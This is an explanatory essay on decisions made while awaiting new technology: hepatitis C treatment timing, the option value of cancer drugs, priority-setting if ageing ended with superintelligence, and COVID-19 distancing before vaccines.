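The old treatment for genotype 1 hepatitis C, the hardest common strain to treat, was 48 weeks of interferon injections with ribavirin pills. It often caused exhaustion and flu-like symptoms, and sometimes depression. Chen and Chen (2017), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness associated with all-oral regimen for chronic hepatitis C in China*, put its cure rate at 65–70% in Chinese patients. Cure rates were much lower in patients who also had HIV. Rockstroh and Bhagani (2013), in *Managing HIV/hepatitis C co-infection in the era of direct acting antivirals*, give rates of no more than 35% for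 those with genotype 1 or 4.

The first direct-acting antivirals for hepatitis C, telaprevir and boceprevir, came out in 2011. They block a protein the virus needs, but patients had to take them with interferon and ribavirin. In one small trial in patients who also had HIV, adding boceprevir raised the cure rate from 29% to 63% and the anaemia rate from 26% to 41%. By then companies were already testing treatments without interferon, which were expected to cure more than 90% of patients with 12 weeks of pills and few side effects.

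Many doctors therefore put off treating patients, which became known as warehousing. *Considerations on bringing warehoused HCV patients into active care* (2017) presents a survey of 168 US practices, 81% of which had warehoused patients in the previous three years. Those practices had put off treating 40% of their patients.

Patients had often reached the same view. For *Qualitative analysis of patient-centered decision attributes associated with initiating hepatitis C treatment*, Zuchowski, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) interviewed 29 American veterans when every available treatment still included interferon. Sixteen took into account drugs that were still in development. One said, "I'm not going to feel that sick for a 40 % cure rate." Another, whose liver damage had reached stage three, wanted whatever treatment was available.

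*Optimizing Patient Treatment Decisions in an Era of Rapid Technological Advances* (Liu, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau, 2013) models this choice mathematically. In each period, the patient can either accept the best treatment available, which is a final choice, or wait while the disease progresses and treatments may improve. Such problems are easiest to solve backwards from the last period, when the patient should take any treatment that does more good than harm. In the period before, they should take a treatment only if it is better than the average result of waiting, and so on back to the present.

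The solution is the lowest effectiveness at which the patient should accept treatment now. This threshold falls over time under conditions that are common in chronic diseases, so a patient may rightly refuse a treatment one year and accept the same one the next. Liu and colleagues found that patients should wait longer if they are healthier or expect a bigger improvement. Older patients should be more willing to accept an existing treatment. As Goldhaber-Fiebert told Mole (2012), treatment costs and risks become easier to justify as severe disease gets closer.

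### What a year of waiting cost

In 2012, Jagpreet Chhatwal, then at the University of Pittsburgh, estimated how much healthy life hepatitis C patients would lose by delaying treatment. His model, described in aidsmap's *Which patients should be prioritised for new hepatitis C treatments?*, compared patients who received telaprevir or boceprevir immediately with similar patients who received the same drugs a year later. Patients with cirrhosis lost about 28 weeks of healthy life by waiting, compared with four weeks for patients at stage F3 and three weeks for those at F0 to F2.

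These figures cover only one side of the rule, but they show how large the improvement has to be. Suppose a better drug is due in a year and will raise the chance of a cure by 20 percentage points. A patient with mild scarring should wait if a cure is worth more than 15 weeks of healthy life (three weeks divided by 0.2). A patient with cirrhosis should wait only if a cure is worth more than 140 weeks, or 2.7 years. It could well be worth that much to them, so the larger loss alone does not prove that they should have accepted treatment in 2012. Avoiding the side effects of interferon is another reason to wait.

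Patients with cirrhosis also faced more danger from the treatment. Rockstroh and Bhagani describe a French trial in which the 2011 drugs caused many severe complications and some deaths, especially among patients with low levels of platelets or the blood protein albumin. Some patients had no real choice, such as a man called Rui, who recalls in *The Lived Experience of Patients Utilizing Second-Generation Direct-Acting Antiviral* that his platelet count was so low that an earlier treatment could have killed him.

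Chhatwal's results on age differ from those of Liu and colleagues because the two studies address different decisions. Chhatwal asked who should go first in a queue for one drug, and his model gives priority to younger patients, who lose more healthy life if they have to wait. Liu and colleagues asked whether a patient should hold out for a better drug, and in their model older patients accept treatment sooner. Although older patients lose less by waiting, they also have fewer years left in which to benefit from a better cure.

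Chen and Chen compared two options for Chinese patients: taking interferon immediately or waiting for the all-oral drugs, which were not yet on sale in China. They assumed that the new drugs would cure 90% of patients and cost $2,000 a week, and they valued each QALY at $21,209. Their simulated patients were 50 years old on average, and most had mild or moderate scarring.

| Years until the new drugs | Health gained, compared with interferon now (QALYs) | Net benefit after extra costs |
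|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | $6,832 |
| 1 | 0.62 | $3,115 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −$1,392 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −$6,899 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −$13,257 |
| 5 | −0.47 | −$20,362 |

For a patient who cared only about health, waiting was worthwhile for up to three years. For the payer, it was worthwhile for only one year, because the new drugs cost about $10,000 more per patient over a lifetime. Each extra year of delay also did more harm than the last, with the loss rising from 0.17 QALYs in the first year to 0.34 in the fifth.

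The results for separate groups of patients are harder to interpret. Chen and Chen found that patients at stages F1 and F2 could wait up to five years and still benefit overall after costs, but those stages made up 87% of the patients in the main calculation, where waiting was no longer worthwhile after one year. They also found that patients with no scarring should take interferon immediately, whereas Liu and colleagues found that the healthiest patients should wait the longest. The average result is probably the safer guide.

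Waiting also becomes more dangerous if the date keeps slipping. Suppose the new drugs are always one year away. Each year, the patient may reasonably decide to wait one more, because nothing they do next will restore the health they have already lost. After five years, they will have lost almost half a QALY compared with taking interferon at the start.

Evidence from patient records also suggests that delay causes harm. aidsmap's *Another study confirms detrimental effects of delaying hepatitis C treatment* describes a study of American veterans' records from 1999 to 2010 by a team including Jeffrey McCombs. McCombs questioned the common practice of "watchful waiting", in which doctors start treatment only once the disease visibly progresses, asking "what do you watch and how long can you wait?" The records end before the all-oral drugs arrived, so researchers can use them to measure what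 patients lost by waiting but not what they later gained.

### When the drugs arrived

Warehousing creates a queue because everyone who has waited wants the new drug at the same time. Aronsohn and Jensen (2011) predicted this for telaprevir and boceprevir. They calculated that a health care provider could start only about three patients a week on treatment. *Arrival of direct antiviral agent therapy for hepatitis C sparks debate* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reported that they also expected at least 500 requests in the first few weeks. One provider would have needed more than three years to start that many patients. They proposed treating people with cirrhosis first. Waiting lists did form.

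The all-oral drugs that followed worked about as well as people had hoped and were much simpler to give. In the survey of 168 practices, 92% said they could handle their patient load. The new obstacle was the price. 2 Minute Medicine's *Novel HCV treatment may be cost effective for some genotypes* gives weekly prices of $7,000 for sofosbuvir and $875 for ledipasvir, the two drugs in the best-known combination, so a 12-week course cost $94,500 before discounts. According to a Senate survey quoted in Hep magazine, nearly 700,000 people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had the virus in the 44 states surveyed. Treating them all at the list price would have cost about $66 billion.

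Insurers and public programmes responded by rationing. The 168 practices reported that only half of the patients eligible for the combination had started or completed treatment. Insurers had refused to pay for another 21%, and 19% were waiting for their insurer's decision. In 2015, when the all-oral drugs were already approved, *Revolutionizing Treatment Outcomes in Hepatitis C* reported that warehousing was at an all-time high.

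*Initial uptake, time to treatment, and real-world effectiveness of all-oral direct-acting antivirals* followed patients of a large health system in Indiana during 2014 and 2015. Only 8.8% had started treatment by the end of the first year and 15% by the end of the second. People paying for themselves started at about 40% of the rate of other patients. Patients with a history of drug abuse were also much less likely to start, so cost was not the only barrier.

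The waiting rule therefore depends on when a particular patient can get the drug. A patient who knew the exact approval date could still have made the wrong choice by ignoring the price, because an insurer might refuse to pay. In Chen and Chen's figures, someone who turns down interferon and gets the new drugs a year later gains 0.62 QALYs. If the drugs go on sale after a year but the patient's insurer refuses to pay for another four years, the patient loses 0.47 QALYs. With an even chance of each, the expected gain falls from 32 weeks of healthy life to about four (0.08 QALYs), though taking interferon after a refusal would limit the loss.

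Patients with mild liver scarring had the best reason to wait for the new drugs, because they lost little from each year of delay. For the same reason, they were likely to wait longest once the drugs arrived. Chhatwal's proposed order put them last, and in Indiana, patients with cirrhosis started treatment at 2.6 times the rate of others. Anyone deciding whether to wait should therefore allow for their likely place in the queue.

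A new technology can be very valuable even if it arrives late. In *HCV-infected patients need access now to new direct-acting antiviral agents*, Sievert, Razavi and colleagues (2015) modelled the effect of delaying access to new hepatitis C drugs in Australia. They estimated that a one-year delay would cause 900 more deaths from liver disease by 2030, and a two-year delay 1,800. But access after two years would still prevent 6,900 of the 8,700 deaths that immediate access would prevent. They also assumed that Australia would treat several times as many patients as before, so better drugs account for only part of the benefit. The letter calls for faster access, and most of its authors had worked for companies that made the drugs, so it should be read with some caution.

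Health systems that could not afford the new drugs could then wait again, this time for the cheap generics that would follow when the patents expired. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of treatment timing considering the future entry of lower-cost generics* compared treating patients immediately at the high price with treating them later at the low one. Immediate treatment almost always gave more health for the money. The patented drugs already cured nearly everyone who took them, so waiting longer could save money but hardly improve the treatment, while patients' livers kept getting worse. The study recommends negotiating a lower price with the manufacturers so that patients don't have to wait.

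## When does a coming technology make it more valuable to keep people alive now?

Most people with hepatitis C had time to wait for a better drug, but someone with advanced cancer may have only months. For that patient, news of a better drug is usually a reason to accept treatment now, because treatment may keep them alive until the new drug arrives.

Health economists calculate this option value of survival as

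option value = (S₁u₁ − S₀u₀) × p × G.

S₁ is the share of treated patients who are still alive when the innovation arrives, and u₁ is the share of those survivors who can still benefit from it. S₀ and u₀ are the same shares for patients without the treatment. The chance that the innovation arrives is p, and G is the QALYs each patient gains from it. Because of the subtraction, patients who would have reached the innovation anyway add nothing to the treatment's option value.

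A treatment can have option value even if it doesn't lengthen life. A drug that slows early Alzheimer's disease, for example, may keep patients well enough for later drugs that work only on mild cases. Option value can also be negative. An antibiotic may leave a patient with bacteria that resist the next antibiotic of the same class.

### The peak at a middle distance

Suppose a disease kills untreated patients at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and a treatment halves the rate to 10%. Untreated patients then live five more years on average, and treated patients live ten. A cure is certain to arrive and will be worth 20 QALYs to anyone alive to take it.

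| Years until the cure | Alive with treatment | Alive without treatment | Option value (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 50% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 15 | 22% | 5% | 3.5 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.9 |

If the cure comes in a year, most patients will live to take it with or without the treatment. If it comes in 30 years, nearly all of them will have died either way. The treatment makes the most difference if the cure comes in between, when half of the treated patients are still alive but most of the untreated ones have died.

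If the death rate is a without treatment and b with it, the option value peaks when the technology arrives after ln(a/b)/(a − b) years, which is 6.9 years here. This always falls between the average survival time without treatment and the average with it, so the option value is highest when the arrival is near but not imminent.

The option value has a lower, broader peak when the cure's arrival date is uncertain. If the cure has a constant arrival rate and an average wait of seven years, the option value is 3.4 QALYs, compared with 5.0 if the date is known, because the cure may come too early or too late for the treatment to matter much. With an average wait of 30 years, uncertainty raises the option value from 0.9 to 2.1 QALYs, because the cure may come while many of the treated patients are still alive.

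### When the cure is weeks away

If the cure is instead six weeks away, the option value of the same treatment is only 0.2 QALYs. The treatment would ordinarily add five years to a patient's life, but nearly all of those years would come after the cure, when the patient no longer needs the treatment.

Other patients have an average of one month to live, and an emergency treatment doubles this to two months. Without a cure, the treatment adds a sixtieth as much life as the long-term treatment. If a cure is six weeks away, the emergency treatment raises the share of these patients who live to take it from about 25% to 50%. Its option value is therefore 5 QALYs, more than twenty times that of the long-term treatment.

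An imminent cure is therefore a reason to move staff and money from slow prevention to short-term rescue. A month on a ventilator may be worth little by itself but can be worth a great deal if a cure arrives at the end of it. But the patient has to be well enough to benefit. If only half the rescued patients could tolerate the cure, the option value of rescue would halve too, though it would still be far higher than that of the long-term treatment.

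### Evidence from cancer drugs

Ipilimumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, went on sale in the United States in March 2011 for melanoma that had spread. An analyst could have estimated its option value at the time. Three other promising melanoma drugs were in final-stage trials. Past cancer drugs with similar early results had a 77% chance of approval, so if the three outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one drug would succeed was 98.8% (1 − 0.23³). Typical trial and approval times suggested that a new drug would arrive in about 30 months.

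Ipilimumab's trial suggested that the drug would leave an extra 5 to 10% of patients alive at 30 months and fit for another drug. Two of the three new drugs suited only about half of patients, which cut the share who could benefit to between 3.3 and 6.7%. Early trials suggested that a new drug would add about nine months of life on average, worth 4.9 months in full health because these patients were very ill. Multiplying the 4.9 months by the share who could benefit gives an option value of only five to ten days of healthy life per patient, or 10–20% of ipilimumab's ordinary benefit. The option value is small because few patients lived for 30 months.

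*The Option Value of Innovative Treatments for Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2017) projects future survival gains from past trends instead of a list of drugs. It estimates survival from American records of patients diagnosed between 2001 and 2010, applies the trial results for nivolumab, another immune drug, and assumes that survival would keep improving at its previous pace.

| Cancer | Life added by nivolumab (months) | Extra from future progress (months) | Extra as a share of the ordinary benefit |
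|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 6.3 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Non-squamous lung | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Squamous lung | 7.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

Nivolumab added the most life in squamous lung cancer but had the least option value there, because survival from that cancer was improving most slowly. These option values are probably too high, because they count everything nivolumab patients would gain from future progress without subtracting what patients on the older drugs would also have gained. In the worked example, leaving out that subtraction would double the option value at seven years, from 5 to 10 QALYs.

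Forecasts for melanoma and a form of leukaemia also fall between 5% and 18% of the ordinary benefit. A wider set of studies, including some on HIV drugs, gives figures of up to 400%.

Delaying a disease can also create option value. Tamoxifen postponed breast cancer in some women until doctors had better treatments to give after surgery. Thornton Snider, Romley and colleagues (2012), in *The Option Value of Innovation*, estimate that counting this benefit raises the drug's value from $200,000 to $248,000 for women who started taking it in 1999.

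Researchers can also measure in hindsight how much patients gained. *Modeling the ex post real option value in metastatic melanoma* (2021) uses American health records to compare ipilimumab with chemotherapy. Ipilimumab's ordinary benefit was 1.74 QALYs. If later immune drugs were available as soon as the patient started treatment, the option value was another 0.92 QALYs. It was 0.33 if they became available after six months, 0.10 after a year and 0.02 after two years.

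The option value in these data falls steadily as the wait gets longer, with no peak in the middle. This is probably because patients usually try a second drug only after the first has failed, so even a drug already on sale can be months away for a particular patient, who has to survive until then.

Wong, To and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evidence of Option Value in Metastatic Melanoma*, studied 721 patients. Of those who started on ipilimumab, 50% lived until September 2014, when American regulators approved the immune drug pembrolizumab, compared with 18% of those who started on chemotherapy. Among the survivors, 45% of the ipilimumab group and 26% of the chemotherapy group later received an immune drug. Wong and colleagues estimated the option value at 3.7 months of life, or 32% of the ordinary benefit.

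That is much more than the forecast for 2011 would have suggested, partly because pembrolizumab was not one of the three drugs in final-stage trials then. But the study probably overstates the gain. Patients who received a later drug lived much longer than those who didn't, but they had to survive long enough to receive it, so they would have lived longer on average even if the drug had done nothing. Wong and To also worked for Genentech, a company that sells cancer drugs.

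### Do patients and doctors act on it?

*Do cancer treatments have option value?* (Li, Basu and colleagues, 2019) examined real treatment decisions, whereas the 201 cancer doctors asked about a coming drug were considering an imaginary patient. The study used insurance records for 1,846 Americans whose melanoma had recently spread, and measured how treatment changed when news about ipilimumab's trials came out.

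After the mid-stage results in May 2009, the odds that a patient had surgery rather than no treatment nearly doubled, while the use of existing drugs alone did not change significantly. The theory predicts this difference, because surgery seemed to help patients live longer and no trial had shown that the existing drugs did.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The increase in surgery was barely statistically significant, and the final-stage results a year later had no significant effect. Li and colleagues suggest that people had already changed their expectations by then. Another event in mid-2009 could also explain the increase, although the same patients' use of cholesterol drugs, which the news should not have affected, did not change.

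### Should health services pay for it?

Patients who live longer because of one drug go on to need others, which also cost money. If a future drug costs as much per QALY as the present one, counting its benefits and costs leaves the present drug's cost per QALY unchanged. In *How Does Option Value Affect the Potential Cost Effectiveness of a Treatment*, Li, Basu and colleagues found that counting future drugs lowered ipilimumab's cost per QALY by only 2.3% at most. With one method of forecasting those drugs, the QALYs gained rose by 6.2% and the extra cost by 3.8%; with the other, they rose by 7.5% and 7.1%.

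Ipilimumab cost about $229,000 per QALY. Even if every later drug were free, ipilimumab's option value would have to equal 53% of its ordinary benefit to bring that down to $150,000. So option value can be important to a patient without changing whether a health service should buy the drug.

This calculation can also easily count the same benefit twice. In the worked example, the treatment adds five years of life if no cure ever comes, and its option value is another 5 QALYs if the cure comes in seven years. Adding them gives 10 QALYs, which is correct if the cure adds 20 QALYs to whatever the patient would have had anyway. But if every cured patient lives another 20 years in good health, whatever treatment they had before, only the 1.3 extra years that come before the cure should be added to the option value. The total is then 6.3 QALYs (1.3 + 5), so a total of 10 is about 60% too high.

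Patients often value a small chance of surviving for a long time more than a guaranteed gain in survival that is equal on average. Part of the reason may be that they hope a better treatment will be invented in the meantime. An analyst who adds a value for hope to the option value of living until better treatments arrive may therefore count some of the same benefit twice.

If health services pay for option value, drug companies can charge more. *The Option Value of Innovative Treatments for Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* estimates nivolumab's option value at about $380 million across new American patients with the three cancers, counting each year of life as worth $150,000. Supporters argue that paying for option value would reward companies for developing drugs that keep people alive. But if a health service pays the maker of the present treatment for 5 QALYs of option value, and later pays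 the maker of the cure the full value of curing those same patients, it pays twice for the same QALYs. Higher prices may also mean that fewer patients receive the present treatment, and so fewer survive to receive the cure.

In *The evolving value assessment of cancer therapies*, an expert panel recommends that assessors consider option value, but accepts that they may have to describe it in words rather than quantify it. This seems sensible when the forecasts are so uncertain, provided that assessors describe the later costs too.

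### If a technology ended ageing

A technology that ended ageing would give people who survive until it arrives far more to live for than a drug that adds a few months of life. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die, in accidents for example, but they would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left.

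Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, but its assumptions also show how valuable it could be to survive until such a technology arrives. Under those assumptions, someone with 40 years left to live would gain another 1,360 years by surviving until then. Raising their chance of doing so by one percentage point would therefore add an average of 13.6 years of life. By comparison, nivolumab added less than eight months in any of the three cancers.

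Because of the same imbalance, Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). He also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, which is often better than either option. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait is about nine years. By then the risk would be 19%, but a fifth of the people alive today would have died.

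If doctors could halve the death rate while people waited for the technology, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would be about 15 years. The risk at launch would be 10%, and fewer people would have died waiting. Keeping people alive now would therefore reduce the pressure to launch a dangerous technology early.

All these results depend heavily on how much the later centuries count. With a yearly death rate m and a discount rate r, the discounted length of a life is 1/(m + r). At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400-year life counts as 33 years and the 40-year life as 18. The gain from living until the technology arrives is 14 years instead of 1,360, and an extra percentage point in the chance of doing so is worth about seven weeks. At the Treasury's 1.5% rate for health, the gain is 39 years.

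Diminishing marginal utility also reduces the gain, but by much less. Bostrom uses a typical measure of how strongly people prefer a safe, shorter life to a gamble on a longer one. If this measure applies directly to length of life, 1,400 years of life are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

### The last mortals

If such a technology arrives, some people will die just before it. The philosopher Regina Rini wrote about them in "The Last Mortals", a 2019 essay in the *Times Literary Supplement* (extracted at length in Fight Aging!'s *Considering the Experience of Being One of the Last Mortals*). Rini imagines scientists agreeing that medicine will have ended illness and ageing by 2119. Most people alive now would die before then, but they would grow old among younger people who could expect to live for centuries.

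Rini argues that dying is worse for the last mortals than it was for earlier generations. The Roman philosopher Seneca advised people to accept death calmly because they could not avoid it. That advice no longer works once death becomes avoidable, because it is reasonable to want to live on and to be upset at missing the chance. Rini also expects the last mortals to envy the young. In York University's *Just who are the winners and losers when biomedical advances eliminate death?*, Rini calls this, in one sense, "the greatest inequity experienced in all human history".

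Fight Aging! replies that every disease medicine learns to cure has its last victims, and that ageing differs only in scale. Many of Frederick Allen's diabetic patients, for example, died a few years before insulin became available. The article also says people probably wouldn't riot over the prospect of their children outliving them by centuries.

Both points seem right. The scale matters, because a young patient who missed insulin lost perhaps fifty years of life, while someone who misses an end to ageing could lose more than a thousand. But narrowly missing a technology is a weak reason for giving someone priority, because somebody will always be the last to miss it. If doctors save everybody who would have died in the month before it arrives, the people who died a month earlier become the ones who missed it most narrowly. The stronger reason for helping someone who would narrowly miss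 it is that a little help may be enough to keep them alive until it arrives.

### The old or the young?

Suppose the end of ageing is ten years away. An 80-year-old has a 40% chance of living that long, and a treatment would raise it to 60%. The same treatment would raise a 30-year-old's chance from 98% to 99%. The treatment therefore adds twenty times as much to the 80-year-old's chance of surviving until ageing ends. If ageing were not about to end, the 30-year-old might have the better claim, because the treatment could keep protecting them for decades.

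If the technology is fifty years away instead, the 80-year-old will almost certainly miss it with or without the treatment. The 30-year-old may well have an even chance of reaching it, so they have more to gain from the treatment. In general, the treatment most benefits people who would otherwise die around the time the technology arrives, as in the worked example.

The answer also depends on what each person would lose by going without. Suppose ageing will end in ten years, and a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old will both die this month unless they receive a drug, but there is only one dose. The dose would give the 30-year-old a 99% chance of living ten years and the 80-year-old a 60% chance, so the 30-year-old should have it if the aim is to get as many people as possible to the arrival. The ratio between their chances is less than two to one. If no technology were coming, the dose might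 give the 30-year-old fifty years and the 80-year-old ten, a ratio of five to one. If the end of ageing were only a year away, the two would have nearly equal claims.

These comparisons are about efficiency, but many people think fairness matters too. On the "fair innings" view, which Bostrom traces to John Harris and Alan Williams, everyone is owed a normal lifespan, and people who would otherwise die before reaching it should have priority. The view appears to favour a 30-year-old over an 80-year-old, who has already had a normal lifespan by today's standards.

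It clearly does so in the case of the single dose. Even if the drug gave the 30-year-old only a 20% chance of surviving until the technology arrives, a strict supporter of fair innings would give it to them. On Bostrom's figures, treating the 80-year-old instead would add about 840 years of life on average, compared with 280 for the 30-year-old.

But the fair innings view gives much less support to prioritizing a healthy 30-year-old who will almost certainly live until the technology arrives anyway. That person will get a normal lifespan and centuries more without the treatment, so giving it to the 80-year-old takes almost nothing from the 30-year-old that the view is meant to protect.

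The fair innings view also depends on what counts as a normal lifespan. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years. An 80-year-old who dies a year before the technology arrives has had a full life by their grandparents' standards, but a very short one by their grandchildren's. If fairness means comparing people who are alive at the same time, those who die just before the technology arrives are among the most unfairly treated.

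Bostrom prefers to compare whole lives instead of current ages. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to him to favour the 10-year-old just because they have lived less, since both will have equally short lives without the drug. By this test, an 80-year-old who will die at 85 is worse off than a healthy 30-year-old who will live for centuries, but better off than a 30-year-old who will die at 35.

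This suggests first helping people who would otherwise die young, then older people who would otherwise miss the technology, and last the people who will reach it anyway. Fair innings and comparing whole lives both support putting the first group ahead. They could still imply different orders for the other two groups if the technology might not arrive, because a healthy 30-year-old might then need the treatment to reach even a normal lifespan.

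A stronger view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that after about 70 years more life adds little for the person living it, so the old have no claim to the extra centuries. He thinks people find this plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which the technology would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them expected them to give up more. The study is good evidence that many old people still value life highly, but it doesn't show how much other people should sacrifice to extend it.

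Age is also only a rough guide to who will miss the technology. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries are younger on average but still have fewer years left than people in rich ones. They would probably get the technology later as well, so a 50-year-old in a poor country could miss it while a 70-year-old in a rich one lives to use it. If priority depended on age alone, the 50-year-old would be passed over despite also dying younger.

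## What did the wait for COVID-19 vaccines show?

A patient with advanced cancer may accept treatment now to live until a better drug arrives. Similarly, in 2020, people all over the world gave up work, schooling and company in the hope of staying uninfected until there was a vaccine. A cancer patient's choice hardly affects other patients' chances, but a person who catches COVID-19 may pass it on, so how careful one person should be depends on what everyone else does.

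### How the models work

Most economists who studied the problem started from the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. Susceptible people can catch the virus, infected people can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. If S and I are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, then

new infections per day = β(1 − d) × S × I.

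Here β measures how easily the virus spreads when everyone behaves normally, and d is the share of risky contact that people avoid by distancing. A fraction γ of infected people recover each day, so each infected person infects β(1 − d)S/γ others on average. Infections fall when that number is below one.

Suppose β/γ is 2. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, halving contact is enough to stop infections from rising. Once half the population is immune, infections fall even without distancing (herd immunity). If nobody distances, many people are still infected when the population reaches that point, and they go on infecting others, so about 80% of the population eventually catches the virus.

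Without a vaccine, even perfectly timed distancing can only cut the share of people infected from that 80% to about 50%, unless people distance forever. If they stop while fewer than half are immune, infections grow again. A vaccine can provide the missing immunity, so distancing until it arrives could spare nearly everyone from infection.

### Why a vaccine and a treatment have different effects

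*Great Expectations* (Makris and Toxvaerd, 2020) added people who choose how much to distance by weighing the burden of distancing against their own risk of falling ill. Everyone in the model knows the day a vaccine or treatment will become available, and either one is free and works perfectly.

People distance more and more as the vaccine's arrival date approaches. In a VoxEU article, Makris and Toxvaerd compare distancing to buying a lottery ticket. The prize is lasting protection, and only people still uninfected when the vaccine arrives can collect it.

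Suppose someone has a 2% risk of infection each week. If the vaccine is 100 weeks away, they have a 13% chance of staying uninfected until then, so being careful this week will probably just postpone the illness. The chance is 82% if the vaccine is ten weeks away and 98% if it is one week away.

A treatment works on people who already have the virus, so someone who catches it the day before the treatment arrives is ill for one day. Someone who catches it the day before a vaccine arrives goes through the whole illness. People who expect a treatment therefore distance less and less as the date approaches, and not at all on the day itself. Early in the epidemic, though, they are more careful than they would be if no treatment were coming, because if they avoid infection until shortly before the treatment arrives, they avoid nearly all of the illness.

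A vaccine or treatment that arrives only when the epidemic has almost died out by itself makes practically no difference to how people behave, even if it is only months away.

A government that cared about everyone's welfare would require substantial distancing from the start and ease it slightly just before the vaccine arrived, when few people would be infected. Individuals distance too little early on because they ignore the risk they pose to others, so the virus is common by the end and they have to be very careful.

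Makris and Toxvaerd conclude that governments should redouble their efforts to control the virus as a vaccine approaches. Their model supports this mainly for countries that have let the virus spread, because an ideal government in the model does slightly less toward the end of the wait. They also suggest paying people a reward when they get vaccinated, to give them more reason to avoid infection until then. The model assumes that only people who have never had the virus come forward, but a real government would have to check whether they had been infected.

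Garibaldi, Pissarides and Moen, in *Static and Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Optimizing Model of Epidemics*, find that people distance too little if they expect a vaccine. If no vaccine is coming, they distance too much, because each hopes that others will catch the virus and bring about herd immunity.

### When nobody knows the date

In 2020 nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive. *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020) assumes a constant 1/52 chance of arrival each week, which makes the average wait a year. In its model, the prospect of a vaccine barely changed how much people worked and shopped.

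Makris and Toxvaerd say the constant rate is a central difference from their own model. People who know the vaccine's arrival date can see it getting closer, but with a constant rate the vaccine is always a year away on average. Someone with a 2% weekly risk of infection has about a 49% chance of getting the vaccine before the virus, and that chance is the same if they are still uninfected after six months without a vaccine. They never reach a point where a little more caution would almost guarantee that they get the vaccine first.

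This may not be the whole explanation. In Eichenbaum and colleagues' model, people can protect themselves only by working and shopping less, and those activities account for a third of infections at the start. Being careful therefore means giving up a lot of income and consumption for limited protection, whatever people expect.

In *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (2023), Schnyder and colleagues dropped the assumption that a vaccine has a constant rate of arrival. In their model, people distance more if they expect the vaccine sooner and if they know its date more precisely. A vaccine that will almost certainly arrive in 11 to 13 months gives people more reason to distance than one that could come next week or in three years, even if the average wait is the same. But the prospect of a vaccine has little effect on their behavior unless they expect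 it before the epidemic would have ended on its own.

The prospect of a vaccine matters a great deal for governments, even with a constant arrival rate, because they can make the virus rarer for everyone, which one careful person can't do. Eichenbaum and colleagues find that if no vaccine is coming, the best policy is to tighten restrictions gradually as infections rise and relax them as the population approaches herd immunity. If a vaccine may come, the best policy is to impose severe restrictions immediately, in the hope that it arrives before many people catch the virus. The prospect of a treatment hardly changes the best policy.

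In the version of the model that includes a possible vaccine, a possible treatment and overstretched hospitals, consumption falls by 22% in the first year under the best restrictions, compared with about 7% if the government does nothing. The restrictions also cut deaths from 0.40% to 0.26% of the population, which would save about half a million American lives even if neither the vaccine nor the treatment ever came.

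### Does a nearer vaccine call for stricter policy?

An earlier expected vaccine arrival doesn't always justify stricter social distancing rules. *Optimal social distancing and the economics of uncertain vaccine arrival* (Iverson, Karp and Peri, 2022) identifies two opposing effects.

Distancing leaves fewer infected people to spread the virus, but more susceptible people who may catch it later. Both effects last until the vaccine arrives. An earlier vaccine therefore reduces the later benefit of having fewer infected people, which is a reason to distance less, but it also gives people who avoided infection less time to catch the virus, which is a reason to distance more.

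Whether an earlier vaccine strengthens the case for distancing depends on how common the virus is. Where it is widespread, someone who avoids it today will probably catch it later unless a vaccine comes soon, so an earlier vaccine makes distancing more worthwhile. Where it is rare, that person will probably stay uninfected even if the vaccine comes late. Distancing then mainly helps by stopping a few cases from growing into an outbreak, which matters more the longer a country has to wait.

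Iverson and colleagues solved their model for over a thousand combinations of assumptions, comparing an average wait for a vaccine of 52 weeks with one of 182 weeks. In a blog post about the paper, they report that the longer wait justified stricter distancing only where the best policy kept infections close to zero, as they thought it did in China, Vietnam and New Zealand. The virus was widespread in the United States in early 2021, and they thought the approaching vaccine was a reason for tighter restrictions there.

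They also used the model to assess the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, which proposed protecting the most vulnerable while everyone else returned to normal life and built up herd immunity. If the average wait for a vaccine is two years, a best-case version of this plan does about as well as the best policy that applies the same rules to everyone. It is still about $2 trillion worse than the best policy with stricter rules for vulnerable people.

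If the average wait is six months, the plan costs $3 trillion more than either alternative in economic losses and deaths, according to CU Boulder's *Strict social distancing complements quick vaccine deployment, researchers find* (2021). An extra 520,000 people aged 65 or over and 380,000 younger people die. Iverson and colleagues conclude that a quick move to herd immunity might be "loosely justified" if the expected wait is over two years, but is catastrophic if it is under one.

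Many of the people who catch the virus under the plan would have caught it anyway if the wait for a vaccine were long, but a vaccine that arrived soon would have protected most of them. The plan also fails to protect the vulnerable, because they can't avoid a virus that almost everyone around them is catching.

The case for the plan therefore depended heavily on when a vaccine was expected. In spring 2020 most experts thought one might take between one and a half and three years, and the plan starts to look defensible somewhere within that range. By October, however, several vaccines were in final-stage trials, and Pfizer announced its results five weeks after the declaration appeared. A government that was still unsure could also have tried distancing first, since it could give up distancing later but could not undo infections.

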